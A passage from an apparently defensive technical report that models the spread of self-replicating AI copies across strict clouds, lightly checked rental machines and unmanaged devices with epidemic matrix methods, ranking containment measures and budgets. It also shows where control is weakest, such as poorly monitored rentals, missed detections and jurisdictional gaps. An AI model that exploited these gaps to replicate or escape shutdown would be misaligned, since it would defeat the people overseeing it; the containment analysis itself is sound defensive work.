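Sampling rentals directly would be much more informative. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 34 copies in the second generation and 86 in the sixth, which is clear evidence of growth. Growth would still be clear if inspections found only half of the copies, giving counts of 17 and 43. Raising the detection rate on strict clouds from 90 to 99 per cent would increase the sixth-generation count there from about 912 to 1,003 but provide no direct evidence about rentals.

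However, random sampling often misses a small outbreak. With the original numbers, the second generation would have 17 copies on 50,000 rentals, and a random sample of 1,000 rentals would miss all of them 71 per cent of the time. If the sample contains no copies, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.3 per cent of rentals, so there could still be as many as 150 copies.

Better tracing on strict clouds may therefore be the cheaper choice early on, since each copy that arrives there can help investigators find where others are running. Tracing works only if copies on the weak platforms regularly make new ones on strict clouds. If that transfer rate were 0.001 instead of 0.20, the 43 copies on rentals in the sixth generation would make an expected 0.04 copies on strict clouds in the next generation, and investigators there would probably see nothing.

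The sample should cover many rental companies, because machines at the same company have the same checks and tend to be alike. Suppose the correlation between machines at one company is 0.1. Inspecting 50 machines at each of 20 companies would then give as much information as about 170 independent inspections, while inspecting five at each of 200 companies would give as much as about 710.

Refusals are harder to deal with. If owners refuse inspection of 200 of the 1,000 sampled machines and investigators find copies on 40 of the other 800, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 4 to 24 per cent. A larger sample with the same refusal rate would not narrow this range. Companies with the weakest controls may also be the most likely to refuse.

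## Ranking interventions by their effect on growth

A containment budget could pay for faster removal on strict clouds, better monitoring at rental companies or patches for neglected devices. An analyst can compare these measures by calculating how much a small change in each entry of K would change the spectral radius.

### Sensitivity to one entry

The sensitivity of ρ to an entry is the change in ρ per unit change in that entry, with the other entries fixed. Caswell (2010), in *Reproductive value, the stable stage distribution*, derives it from the two eigenvectors. Suppose K changes by a small amount ΔK. The spectral radius then changes by some Δρ and the stable type mix by some Δ*v*, and the new values must still satisfy the eigenvector equation:

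(K + ΔK)(*v* + Δ*v*) = (ρ + Δρ)(*v* + Δ*v*).

Multiplying out, cancelling K*v* against ρ*v* and dropping products of two small changes leaves

KΔ*v* + ΔK*v* = ρΔ*v* + Δρ*v*.

The next step is to multiply both sides from the left by the reproductive values *w*. Because *w*K = ρ*w*, the first terms on the two sides become equal and cancel, leaving *w*ΔK*v* = Δρ(*w*·*v*). If only the entry in row *i* and column *j* changes, then

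sensitivity of ρ to *K*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ*v*ⱼ / (*w*·*v*).

An entry therefore matters more if many copies run on the parent's host type and if a copy on the destination type contributes a lot to later growth. (Caswell uses the letters *v* and *w* the other way round.)

For the rentals' own entry, the reproductive value is 1, the share of copies is 0.712 and *w*·*v* is 0.752, so the sensitivity is 0.946. Lowering that entry by 0.01 lowers ρ by about 0.0095. The same reduction in the strict clouds' own entry lowers ρ by only 0.00025.

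Caswell published this formula in 1978 for plant and animal populations divided into life stages. He traces the underlying mathematics to Jacobi in 1846. Epidemiologists now apply the formula to the next-generation matrix, as Vizi and Korir (2025) do in *Eigenvector-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Contact Patterns in Epidemic Modeling*.

### Elasticities

Sensitivities compare equal absolute changes, which can be misleading. Lowering an entry by 0.10 is a modest change if the entry is 1.20, but it closes the route completely if the entry is 0.10. Elasticity is the percentage change in ρ for a 1 per cent change in an entry:

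elasticity of ρ to *K*ᵢⱼ = (*K*ᵢⱼ / ρ) × *w*ᵢ*v*ⱼ / (*w*·*v*).

For the rentals' own entry, this is (1.20/1.24) × 0.946 = 0.915, so cutting that entry by 1 per cent lowers ρ by about 0.92 per cent.

The elasticities of all the entries sum to one, so each can be read as a share of the total. *Reliability of Conservation Actions Based on Elasticity Analysis of Matrix Models* (Mills, Doak and Wisdom, 1999) attributes this result partly to a 1986 paper by de Kroon and colleagues. The sum of *w*ᵢ*K*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over all entries is *w*K*v*, which equals ρ(*w*·*v*), and dividing by ρ(*w*·*v*) gives one. Equivalently, raising every entry by 1 per cent must raise ρ by 1 per cent.

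| Share of total elasticity, new copies on … | made by copies on strict clouds | made by copies on rentals | made by copies on devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict clouds | 0.61% | 1.76% | 0.15% |
| lightly checked rentals | 1.76% | 91.51% | 1.33% |
| unmanaged devices | 0.15% | 1.33% | 1.39% |
| *column total* | *2.5%* | *94.6%* | *2.9%* |

These shares also describe ancestry. If someone traced a copy in a distant generation back through its ancestors, the parent and the new copy would both be on rentals in about 92 of every 100 steps.

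Strict clouds hold 16 per cent of copies in the stable type mix and devices hold 12 per cent, yet output from devices has slightly more effect on growth. Counting copies is therefore a poor way to rank host types. *What $R_0$ Deletes* (2026) examines the same problem in contact data from 177 countries, comparing the age groups that drive an epidemic with those that have most of the infections. The eigenvectors representing these two patterns differed by a median angle of 26 degrees.

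### From entries to measures

A real intervention usually changes several entries at once. For example, if every copy on a rental had less time to act, every entry in the rentals column would shrink. For small changes, the analyst can estimate the combined effect by multiplying each affected entry's elasticity by the percentage change in that entry and adding the results. *Persistence of Pathogens with Short Infectious Periods in Seasonal Tick Populations* adds elasticities in this way to compare three routes by which ticks acquire an infection.

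| Effect of the measure | Entries it lowers | Fall in ρ from a 1 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on rentals make fewer attempts | Rentals column | 0.95% |
| Fewer new copies on rentals survive | Rentals row | 0.95% |
| Both of these effects | Rentals column and row | 1.89% |
| Fewer copies reach rentals from other host types | Rentals row, except their own entry | 0.03% |
| Copies on devices make fewer attempts | Devices column | 0.03% |
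| Copies on strict clouds make fewer attempts | Strict-clouds column | 0.03% |
| Set-ups fail more often on every host type | All nine entries | 1.00% |

The row and column for a host type always have the same total elasticity, *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ/(*w*·*v*). Multiplying the row by any positive number also has the same effect on ρ as multiplying the column by that number. Halving either the number of copies that start on rentals or the number that each rental copy makes would bring ρ to 0.71, so the choice between them can be based on cost and feasibility.

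Better monitoring at a rental company might both leave existing copies less time for attempts and remove more new ones before they could begin copying. Each effect lowers the rentals' own entry, so that entry's elasticity counts twice. The elasticities of measures can therefore add up to more than one, unlike those of entries.

The analyst needs to establish exactly which entries a measure affects. For example, if every new machine required an identity check, the whole rentals row would fall. But if a copy already on a rental could start more machines from its existing account, the check would stop only newcomers, and a 1 per cent reduction in their arrivals would lower ρ by 0.03 per cent instead of 0.95. A company might report the same number of refused applications in either case.

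Ranking measures also requires converting the size of each one into its effect on K. *Quantifying the invasion risk of West Nile virus* does this with the chain rule, multiplying the sensitivity to each entry by the rate at which that entry changes with the parameter, then adding the products. In the earlier formula for copies on television boxes, with an average life of 10.4 days, a 1 per cent higher removal rate lowers the number of completed set-ups by 1.06 per cent if each takes 28 hours and by 1.33 per cent if each takes 150 hours. Faster removal affects slow copies more because they are more likely to be partway through a set-up when someone removes them.

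### Dividing by cost

The best use of a little more money is the measure with the highest ratio of elasticity to the cost of a 1 per cent cut. The elasticity for rental output is 37 times that for strict-cloud output and 33 times that for device output. If a 1 per cent cut in strict-cloud output cost $10,000, a 1 per cent cut in rental output would be the better purchase at any price up to about $370,000. Nobody has published such costs for AI copies, but the elasticities differ so much that rough estimates may be enough.

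The margins are often narrower in wildlife management. Baxter, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Accounting for management costs in sensitivity analyses of matrix population models*, studied the helmeted honeyeater, an endangered Australian bird. Measures to improve its survival looked better on elasticities alone, but protecting nests was the better choice once the researchers included costs.

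*Incorporating Uncertainty of Management Costs in Sensitivity Analyses of Matrix Population Models*, by Salomon, McCarthy and colleagues, also considers an overabundant koala population on Snake Island in Victoria, where managers wanted to reduce growth. Cutting survival by a given percentage, which managers could do by moving koalas to the mainland, lowered growth about 3.2 times as much as cutting births by the same percentage. But moving a koala cost $300 to $400, while a contraceptive implant cost $100 to $120. At the midpoints of these ranges, moving a koala also cost about 3.2 times as much, so the two measures were equally good value, and an error in either cost could make one better value than the other.

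For such cases, Salomon and colleagues propose splitting the budget in the way most likely to achieve an acceptable effect per dollar. This meant dividing the money between measures when the target was modest, and spending it all on the measure with the greatest potential effect when the target was ambitious.

The analyst should also ask how much each measure can change its matrix entry. Catherine Pfister analysed 30 field populations of plants and animals and found no matrix entry that both varied widely and had a large effect on growth. Host types need not follow this pattern, but the entry with the highest elasticity may still be hard to change. In the running example, even a small change to that entry would be worthwhile, because cutting rental output by 1.2 per cent lowers ρ as much as halving strict-cloud output.

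### When cuts are large

Elasticities describe the effects of very small changes. To forecast the effect of halving an entry, an analyst might multiply ρ by 0.5 raised to the power of the elasticity. This is equivalent to applying the same elasticity to many small cuts in succession. The next table compares this forecast with the spectral radius of the changed matrix.

| Change | Forecast from elasticities | Actual spectral radius |
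|---|---|---|
| Rentals' own entry halved | 0.658 | 0.751 |
| All output from rentals halved | 0.644 | 0.707 |
| All output from devices halved | 1.216 | 1.228 |
| All output from strict clouds halved | 1.219 | 1.227 |

The forecast is always too optimistic. *A Sharpened Condition for Strict Log-Convexity of the Spectral Radius* (Altenberg, 2012) sets out the theorem behind this, which builds on work by Kingman, Friedland and Nussbaum. The logarithm of the spectral radius is a convex function of the logarithms of the matrix entries. The forecast follows a straight line that touches this curve at the present matrix, and a convex curve never drops below such a line. As an entry shrinks, growth depends more on other routes, so each further percentage cut in that entry reduces growth less.

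The forecast is still useful for ruling measures out. If it stays above one, the measure cannot stop growth by itself. If it falls below one, the analyst has to calculate the new spectral radius, because it may be higher than the forecast. For example, a 21 per cent cut in the rentals' own entry gives a forecast of 1.00 but leaves ρ at 1.01.

Large cuts can also change the ranking. Devices have a slightly higher elasticity than strict clouds, but halving strict-cloud output lowers ρ slightly more than halving device output. The order switches when the cut reaches about 25 per cent. Copies on devices often make other copies on devices, so early cuts there also shorten these local chains. Later cuts then have less to remove. The difference is trivial here, but a similar reversal could matter when choosing between two expensive measures.

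After a large cut, the analyst should recalculate all the elasticities. Once the rentals' own entry falls from 1.20 to 0.60, output from rentals accounts for 51 per cent of the total, devices for 39 per cent and strict clouds for 10 per cent. Rentals' advantage over devices shrinks from 33-fold to 1.3-fold, so a further cut on devices would be better value if it cost a quarter less than one on rentals. Planning the whole budget with the original elasticities would put too much of it into rentals.

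Rankings also shift when conditions change for other reasons. *Assessing the role of children in the COVID-19 pandemic in Belgium* (Angeli, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) calculated elasticities for nine age groups in 34 successive contact surveys. People aged 18 to 29 accounted for 29 per cent of the total elasticity on 18 March 2021 but only 9 per cent on 28 April, when children aged 6 to 11 accounted for 38 per cent. *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* (Miura, Leung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in a model of mpox. At the start of the outbreak, people aged 15 to 24 were the best group to vaccinate to reduce either infections or deaths. By day 200, the best groups to vaccinate to reduce deaths were people aged 15 to 19 and children under five.

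### Measures with opposing effects

Some measures lower one entry of the matrix and raise another. Suppose tighter checks halve the number of new copies on strict clouds, but the copies that fail there try elsewhere and raise the number starting on rentals by 2 per cent. Multiplying each elasticity by the size of its change gives a fall in the spectral radius of about 1.3 per cent from the first effect and a rise of 1.9 per cent from the second. The spectral radius of the new matrix does rise, to 1.25, even though the measure would look like a success on strict clouds.

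Adding elasticities without weighting them by the size of each change can wrongly predict whether population growth will rise or fall. Mills and colleagues tested this using field data on prairie chickens, desert tortoises and killer whales. They changed pairs of vital rates, such as survival and growth, to the lowest or highest values on record. For the tortoise, unweighted sums predicted the wrong direction in 15 per cent of cases. Weighting by the size of each change helped considerably, but some predictions were still in the wrong direction. Calculating the new spectral radius directly avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

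### When errors in K reverse the ranking

The ranking depends on estimates that may be badly wrong. The next table changes the rentals' and devices' own entries and leaves the other seven unchanged.

| Rentals' own entry | Devices' own entry | Spectral radius | Elasticity of rental output | Elasticity of device output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 95% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 86% | 9% |
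| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 21% | 69% |
| 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 71% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 18% | 80% |

If the devices' entry is correct, an error in the rentals' entry matters little to the decision. Devices become the better target only when the rentals' entry is below about 0.57, and ρ is then about 0.73, so growth cannot sustain itself anyway. The last row is more worrying because growth is supercritical and an analyst who relied on the original estimates would concentrate on rentals when devices were the better target.

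Rankings are least stable when two host types have similar own entries and copies rarely move between them. With the notation used earlier for two types, where *a* and *d* are their own entries and *b* and *c* the transfer rates, type 1's share of the total elasticity is

½ × [1 + (*a* − *d*) / √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)].

Suppose *a* is 1.20 and both transfer rates are 0.01. Raising *d* from 1.15 to 1.25 then cuts type 1's share from 96 to 4 per cent, although the spectral radius rises only from 1.20 to 1.25. An estimate of K can therefore be precise enough to predict continued growth but not to choose where to intervene. Spending on both types, or measuring *a* and *d* more precisely, is then safer than following the ranking.

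Merging host types can also hide a reversal in the ranking. The powerful, neglected home computers considered earlier had an own entry of 1.30, so they would probably rank above rentals if treated as a separate type. The three-type matrix includes them in a group that accounts for only 2.9 per cent of the elasticity.

Mills and colleagues describe a way to test a ranking, which is to simulate many matrices with entries drawn from their plausible ranges and count how often each measure comes first. For AI copies, a practical version would be:

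1. Set a plausible range for each entry, including any links between errors.
2. Calculate what each affordable measure does to ρ, using the measure's full planned size.
3. Repeat this for many matrices, including some with low values for the leading host type and high values for its rivals.
4. Set aside the matrices that are already subcritical, and see whether the same measure comes first in the rest.

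The ranges deserve as much care as the simulation. In the killer whale data, raising the upper limit of one maturation rate by 0.03 was enough for the second-ranked survival rate to overtake the first, even though the first had an original elasticity 40 per cent greater. A range can be too wide because the data are poor, or too narrow because the observation period was short. Angeli and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty in their contact data probably affects which differences between age groups are statistically significant.

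If different measures come first in different matrices, the analyst can look for the entry that best predicts which measure comes first. Elasticities are a starting point because they also show which parameters need accurate measurement, as *Modeling the Impact of Climate Change* notes in a study of Rift Valley fever. But the entry that matters most for a ranking can have a low elasticity. In the running example, the devices' own entry has an elasticity of only 1.4 per cent, yet raising it from 0.60 to 1.10 puts devices first if the rentals' own entry is really 0.90.

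## Deciding how much containment is enough

Elasticities show where a small cut in copying slows growth most, but a defender also needs to know how large a cut will bring the spectral radius below one. The required size depends on which copying the containment measure affects.

### The same cut everywhere

If a measure cuts every entry of K by a fraction *c*, the spectral radius falls from ρ to (1 − *c*)ρ. This is below one if *c* exceeds 1 − 1/ρ. In the running example, a uniform cut must exceed 1 − 1/1.2405, or 19.4 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same rule to decide what share of a uniformly mixing population to vaccinate.

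### A cut to one host type

Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003) introduced the type reproduction number, *T*, as a threshold for measures aimed at particular host types in *A new method for estimating the effort required to control an infectious disease*. For rentals, *T* is the expected number of copies on rentals that descend from one copy on a rental, directly or through other host types, with each chain followed only until it first returns to a rental.

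A copy on a rental makes 1.20 new ones on rentals directly. It also makes 0.20 on strict clouds and 0.10 on devices, and these can make more copies on either type before any descendant reaches a rental. Let *x* and *y* be the expected totals on strict clouds and devices during these detours. Then

*x* = 0.20 + 0.30*x* + 0.10*y* and *y* = 0.10 + 0.05*x* + 0.60*y*,

which gives *x* = 0.327 and *y* = 0.291. Each of these copies makes an average of 0.10 on rentals, so detours add 0.062, and *T* = 1.262.

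Copies on rentals, counted this way, form a one-type branching process with mean *T*. Each detour is finite on average, so the whole population dies out if *T* is below one. Every chain counted in *T* includes exactly one arrival on a rental, so a measure that removes a fraction *c* of all such arrivals multiplies *T* by 1 − *c*. Growth ends if *c* exceeds 1 − 1/*T*, or 20.75 per cent.

Scaling a host type's row has the same effect on ρ as scaling its column, so the threshold is the same for a measure that reduces how many new copies are made by copies on rentals. If monitoring reduces both this number and the number of copies that reach rentals by the same fraction, a reduction of 11 per cent in each is enough.

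The targeted cut is larger than the uniform one but prevents fewer copies. Copies on rentals produce 86 per cent of all new copies in the stable type mix, so cutting their output by 20.75 per cent initially prevents 17.9 per cent of new copies, compared with 19.4 per cent for the uniform cut.

The calculation also requires an analyst to know only that 0.062 copies return to rentals through the untargeted types, not which of those types they pass through. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* uses the same simplification in its model, which combines cats and wild carnivores into one host type. The number of dogs that need vaccination depends on how many infections these animals pass to dogs, not on which species pass them.

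To compare targets of different sizes, *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* multiplies each group's threshold by its share of the population. Applying this to Hethcote and Yorke's gonorrhoea matrix, with a core of one person in 51, gives the following figures.

| People to immunise | Reproduction number | Share of that group needed | Share of everyone |
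|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 1.25 | 20% | 20% |
| Core only | 1.43 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Everyone outside the core | 2.50 | 60% | 59% |

If rentals are 5 per cent of hosts, the equivalent measure is to secure a fifth of rentals, or about 1 per cent of all hosts. But an infected person who meets a vaccinated one loses that chance to infect someone, whereas a copy that fails on a secured rental might immediately try another. In that case, securing a fifth of rentals would slow copies down but reduce arrivals by less than a fifth.

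### Cutting single pathways

Some measures affect only part of a row or column. A rental company might stop existing accounts from starting more machines, for example, without affecting new customers. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control targeting contacts between types*, cover such cases with the target reproduction number. Let K_S be a matrix that keeps the targeted entries of K and has zeros elsewhere. Then

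*T*_S = ρ(K_S(I − K + K_S)⁻¹).

The inverse sums all chains that avoid the targeted pathways, and K_S adds one step along a targeted pathway. Cutting every targeted entry by more than the fraction 1 − 1/*T*_S ends growth. This definition comes from the 2015 erratum. The original formula could also include untargeted entries when the target covered parts of several rows and columns, although the worked examples used the correct matrix.

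| Copying that the measure reduces | Target reproduction number | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| All copying | 1.241 | 19.39% |
| All output from rentals and devices | 1.249 | 19.93% |
| All output from rentals | 1.262 | 20.75% |
| Only copying from rentals to rentals | 1.279 | 21.82% |
| All output from strict clouds | None | No cut is enough |
| All output from devices | None | No cut is enough |

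Shuai and colleagues prove that this ordering holds generally. If growth is supercritical, targeting additional pathways always lowers the percentage cut needed. The differences are small here because nearly all growth comes from the rentals' own entry.

They can be much larger when growth depends on a loop. For two types whose diagonal entries *a* and *d* are below one, with transfer rates *b* and *c* between them, the target reproduction number for either transfer is *bc*/[(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)]. In Matsuoka's example of networked and isolated agents, this is 0.22/0.1375 = 1.6. Defenders could end growth by blocking more than 37.5 per cent of compromises in one direction or 21 per cent in each direction.

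The two directions need the same cut because every loop between two types uses each direction equally often. In a cholera model with people and water as the two types, keeping faeces out of the water must therefore be as effective as keeping people from drinking contaminated water. With three types, the required cuts can differ, for instance if two communities share a water source and only one gets clean water or better sanitation.

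### When no cut to the target is enough

The last two rows of the table have no reproduction number because copies would keep spreading even without the targeted type. Rentals and devices alone, for example, have a spectral radius of 1.22. The analyst should first calculate the spectral radius of the untargeted types. If it is above one, the measure needs to target more types.

Short studies can easily miss this failure. Suppose investigators follow the descendants of copies on strict clouds and count first returns to those clouds. The average per founder is 0.30 after one generation, 0.43 after five and 0.81 after ten. It passes one in the twelfth generation and then rises without limit, because the population on rentals and devices keeps growing and sending copies back. Investigators who stopped after five generations would conclude that strict clouds posed no problem.

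*Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* reports a similar warning sign. Some published estimates of the type reproduction number for badgers, between 1.03 and 1.35, rose with the length of the observation period. This would be consistent with cattle sustaining the infection alone, in which case no amount of control in badgers could eliminate it. If the type reproduction numbers for both animals were above one but finite, neither species could sustain the infection alone, and sufficient control in either would eliminate it.

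### Isolation and suppression

Defenders might try to stop copies from moving between host types instead of reducing growth within each type. Even with every transfer removed, the spectral radius is still 1.20, which is the rentals' own entry in the matrix. The next table shows how a population of 100 copies, starting in the stable type mix, changes over ten generations.

| Host type | Copies at start | After ten generations, transfers unchanged | After ten generations, all transfers blocked |
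|---|---|---|---|
| Strict clouds | 16 | 142 | 0 |
| Lightly checked rentals | 71 | 614 | 441 |
| Unmanaged devices | 12 | 107 | 0 |

Isolation protects the other two types completely but prevents less than a third of the copies on rentals. It is valuable if copies on strict clouds could do more harm, or if defenders need time to organise against rentals. It has to stay in place because a leak after ten generations would come from a much larger population.

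The outcome for strict clouds also matches a test from epidemiology for whether a reservoir exists. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (2002) defines a reservoir relative to a population that officials want to protect. If infection cannot persist in that population after all transmission to and from other populations stops, a reservoir exists outside it. Copies in strict clouds disappear once transfers stop, so by this test the reservoir is outside them.

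Isolation can end growth only if every host type is subcritical on its own. If the rentals' own entry is 0.90 and all six transfer rates are 0.3, the spectral radius is 1.26. The target reproduction number for all the transfers together is then 2.18, so blocking more than 54 per cent of them is enough to end growth.

Defenders can also separate hosts by fully protecting the types that connect them. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2022) study such a barrier, or *cordon sanitaire*, in *Optimal vaccinations*. In their example, 12 groups form a ring, and each case infects one person in each neighbouring group. Vaccinating every fourth group splits the ring into chains of three and lowers the reproduction number from 2 to 1.41. Other ways of using the same number of doses lower it further.

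They also prove that a barrier is never the worst use of a budget. Once the groups are separate, the fastest-growing part alone determines the reproduction number. Extra spending on any other part doesn't lower that number, so there is always a more expensive plan that performs no better.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose defenders can reduce the output of host type *j* to a fraction *x*ⱼ of its present level, at a cost that rises as *x*ⱼ falls. They want the smallest spectral radius that their budget allows. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (Preciado, Zargham and colleagues, 2013) solves a continuous-time version with geometric programming.

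The method uses the Collatz–Wielandt bound, in which the largest growth ratio λ of a trial population *u* is never below the spectral radius. The computer therefore minimises λ over *x* and *u* together, subject to the budget and to one condition for each host type *i*:

(*K*ᵢ₁*x*₁*u*₁ + *K*ᵢ₂*x*₂*u*₂ + *K*ᵢ₃*x*₃*u*₃) / (λ*u*ᵢ) ≤ 1.

The left side is a posynomial, a sum of products of powers with positive coefficients. Replacing each variable with its logarithm makes the problem convex, so any plan that small changes can't improve is the best plan overall. Computers can solve such problems efficiently even for large networks.

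The cost function must also be convex on this logarithmic scale. One that qualifies is 1/*x* − 1 million dollars for each host type, which makes halving output cost $1 million and quartering it $3 million. In the running example, these invented costs give the following results:

- Cutting every type equally to reach a spectral radius of one costs $720,000, while cutting only rentals costs $260,000.
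- Up to a budget of about $860,000, the best plan spends everything on rentals, and the spectral radius falls to 0.73.
- With $2 million, the best plan spends about $1.6 million on rentals and $0.4 million on devices, for a spectral radius of 0.55. Spending it all on rentals would give 0.64.

With a $260,000 budget, spending on devices would be worthwhile only if cuts there cost less than about a twelfth as much as cuts on rentals. Preciado and colleagues also found that some places should get no money. They planned spending on infection prevention and faster recovery for 56 major airports joined by 1,843 direct flights. In the cheapest plan that contained the outbreak, airports receiving fewer than 5 million passengers a year from the others got nothing, those receiving 5 to 8 million got only recovery measures, and the busiest got both. Some airports got more money than airports more central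 to the network, so ranking airports by their connections would have given a worse plan.

*Traffic Control for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (2013) adds the option of paying to restrict traffic on individual routes. The same program could compare removing AI copies faster at rental companies with blocking transfers from those companies.

Real costs may not fit these assumptions. If persuading a rental company to cooperate takes a large initial payment and further cuts are cheap, cost is not convex in the required sense, and the method may miss the best plan. If there are only a few host types, the analyst can instead solve the problem separately for each choice of companies to pay.

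Vaccination studies often assume that every dose costs the same. The total cost is then proportional to 1 − *x*, and the minus sign also puts it outside this form. The best plan then depends on whether the spectral radius is convex or concave in the remaining fractions. Suppose two host types are equally large, each copy on either type makes 1.20 new ones, and the budget can either halve both outputs or eliminate one.

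| Where copies make new ones | Spectral radius if both outputs are halved | Spectral radius if one output is eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Only on their own type (convex) | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Only on the other type (concave) | 0.60 | 0 |

Hill and Longini conjectured that the function is convex if all eigenvalues of K are nonnegative real numbers, and concave if all are real and only one is positive. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2022), in *The effective reproduction number*, show that the conjecture can fail in general, but prove it for matrices that become symmetric after rescaling the host types.

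The running example meets this condition, because the product of the transfer rates around the three types is 0.001 in both directions. Its eigenvalues are all positive, so the function is convex, and each further cut of the same size to one type reduces growth by less. A matrix estimated from data would rarely meet the condition exactly, so an analyst with linear costs should start the optimisation from several plans and compare the results.

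### A margin for errors in K

A cut of 20.75 per cent is enough only if K is exactly right. Suppose the estimate of 1.20 for the rentals' own entry comes from 25 observed copies. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is about 1.56. The type reproduction number could then be 1.62, which requires a cut of 38 per cent. If spreading is as unequal across copies as in the Kimi-K2.6 simulations of shared documents, the upper limit is about 1.94 and the required cut is 50 per cent. Observing 400 copies instead of 25 would lower that required cut to about 31 per cent, so better data could make a large part of the margin unnecessary.

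Britton and Becker (2000), in *Estimating the immunity coverage required to prevent epidemics in a community of households*, take a similar approach to vaccination. They use outbreak sizes in a sample of households to estimate their model's parameters, with confidence bounds.

Errors about untargeted types can matter even more. In the next table, the rentals' own entry stays at 1.20 and only the devices' own entry changes.

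| Devices' own entry | Type reproduction number of rentals | Cut needed on rentals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.26 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 1.37 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 1.53 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 5.80 | 83% |
| 1.00 | None | No cut is enough |

Adding a fixed margin to every cut, such as ten percentage points, would be enough if the devices' entry was estimated at 0.60 but is actually 0.90, though not if it is actually 0.99. If that entry might be near one, some of the margin should go towards controls on devices.

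When the entries can vary independently, the analyst can set each one to its highest plausible value and choose cuts that bring the matrix's largest eigenvalue below one. This may be too cautious if the data rule out all of those values occurring together. Han (2014), in *Data-Driven Allocation of Vaccines for Controlling Epidemic Outbreaks*, proposes planning for the worst network consistent with the observed spread, instead of fitting one network and treating it as correct. The plan still depends on copies behaving as they did during data collection, and copies that respond to controls could need a larger cut.

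### Why just below one is not enough

A spectral radius of 0.99 guarantees eventual extinction, but the decline is slow and a single new escape can still lead to many copies. The next table is for one host type, where each copy has a Poisson number of successors. Totals include the founder.

| Spectral radius | Generations for the population to halve | Average total copies per founder | Chance that a founder's line reaches 100 copies in total |
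|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.1% |

If each generation lasts a week, a population with a spectral radius of 0.99 takes about 16 months to halve. With ten new escapes per generation, it would settle at 1,000 copies, compared with the 50 calculated earlier for a spectral radius of 0.80.

A little extra money can therefore make a large difference near the threshold. In Preciado and colleagues' airport example, the minimum plan made infections decline at a rate of 0.001 per unit of time. A 50% larger budget raised the rate to 0.342, which shortened the halving time from 693 units to 2. In the running example, raising the rental budget from $260,000 to $390,000 lowers the spectral radius from 1.00 to 0.92, and the population then halves about every eight generations.

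Even an adequate cut can seem to fail at first. Suppose all 100 copies are on rentals when defenders reduce output there by 25 per cent. The spectral radius falls to 0.95, but each copy on a rental still makes an average of 1.125 new ones. The total rises to 114 by the second generation and doesn't drop below 100 until the sixth. Defenders should compare the count with this forecast before deciding that the cut has failed.

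A host that has run a copy may also be easier to enter again, for example because the owner removed the copy without changing a stolen password. In *The minimum effort required to eradicate infections in models with backward bifurcation*, Safan, Heesterbeek and Dietz (2006) study diseases in which a first infection makes people more susceptible to another. If the increase is large enough, an established infection can persist even when the reproduction number is below one, and eliminating it takes more effort than preventing it from becoming established. A reduction in spread that would stop the first few copies might therefore be too small once many hosts have run one.

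## Containing copies when the niche is beyond one's authority

The cuts calculated above assume somebody can make them. A defender who runs or regulates the strict clouds may have no power over lightly checked rentals, which may belong to other companies or be in other countries. In the four-country chain that Air and colleagues ran, the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers expect borders to be a much greater obstacle for anyone trying to shut such an agent down.

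### The burden that a niche exports

Suppose rentals hold a steady 1,000 copies because they have no room for more. In each generation, these copies make 200 new ones on strict clouds and 100 on unmanaged devices, and the new copies make more in turn. In the calculation of the type reproduction number, each rental copy leads to an average of 0.327 copies on strict clouds and 0.291 on devices before any descendant returns to a rental. The 1,000 copies therefore support a steady 327 on strict clouds and 291 on devices, or about 620 on host types where copies would otherwise die out.

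| Measure | Copies on strict clouds | Copies on devices | Total outside rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 291 | 618 |
| Halve transfers out of rentals | 164 | 145 | 309 |
| Halve reproduction outside rentals | 244 | 152 | 396 |
| Do both | 122 | 76 | 198 |
| Halve arrivals on strict clouds only | 162 | 270 | 432 |
| Stop all new copies on strict clouds | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Halving the transfers halves the burden, because half as many copies arrive and each still starts a line of the same average size. Halving reproduction outside the rentals reduces the burden less, because copies on rentals make 300 of the 618 directly. About 300 would remain even if the copies outside left no successors.

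The last two rows are for a defender who controls only the strict clouds. Even perfect controls there would leave 250 copies on devices, because rentals supply the devices directly.

None of these measures affects the 1,000 copies on rentals, so the defender has to keep the measures in place. If the halved transfers returned to their old level, the burden would rise from 309 back to 566 within three generations.

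To reduce the number of copies on the rentals themselves, the defender has to work through other people, by helping or pressuring them. Computer security and polio eradication provide evidence on how well this works.

### Conficker and machines that nobody maintained

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A coalition of companies and researchers largely cut off the worm's creators from infected machines by registering or blocking the internet domains those machines contacted for instructions.

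Cleaning the machines was much harder. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used connections to those domains to track the clean-up in 62 countries. They found that nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. At the peak, infections ranged from about 0.01 per cent to more than 1 per cent of broadband subscribers, depending on the country. Infections then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, by about 23 per cent in the slowest and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest. At the median rate, removing half the infections takes about 18 months and removing 90 per cent takes nearly five years.

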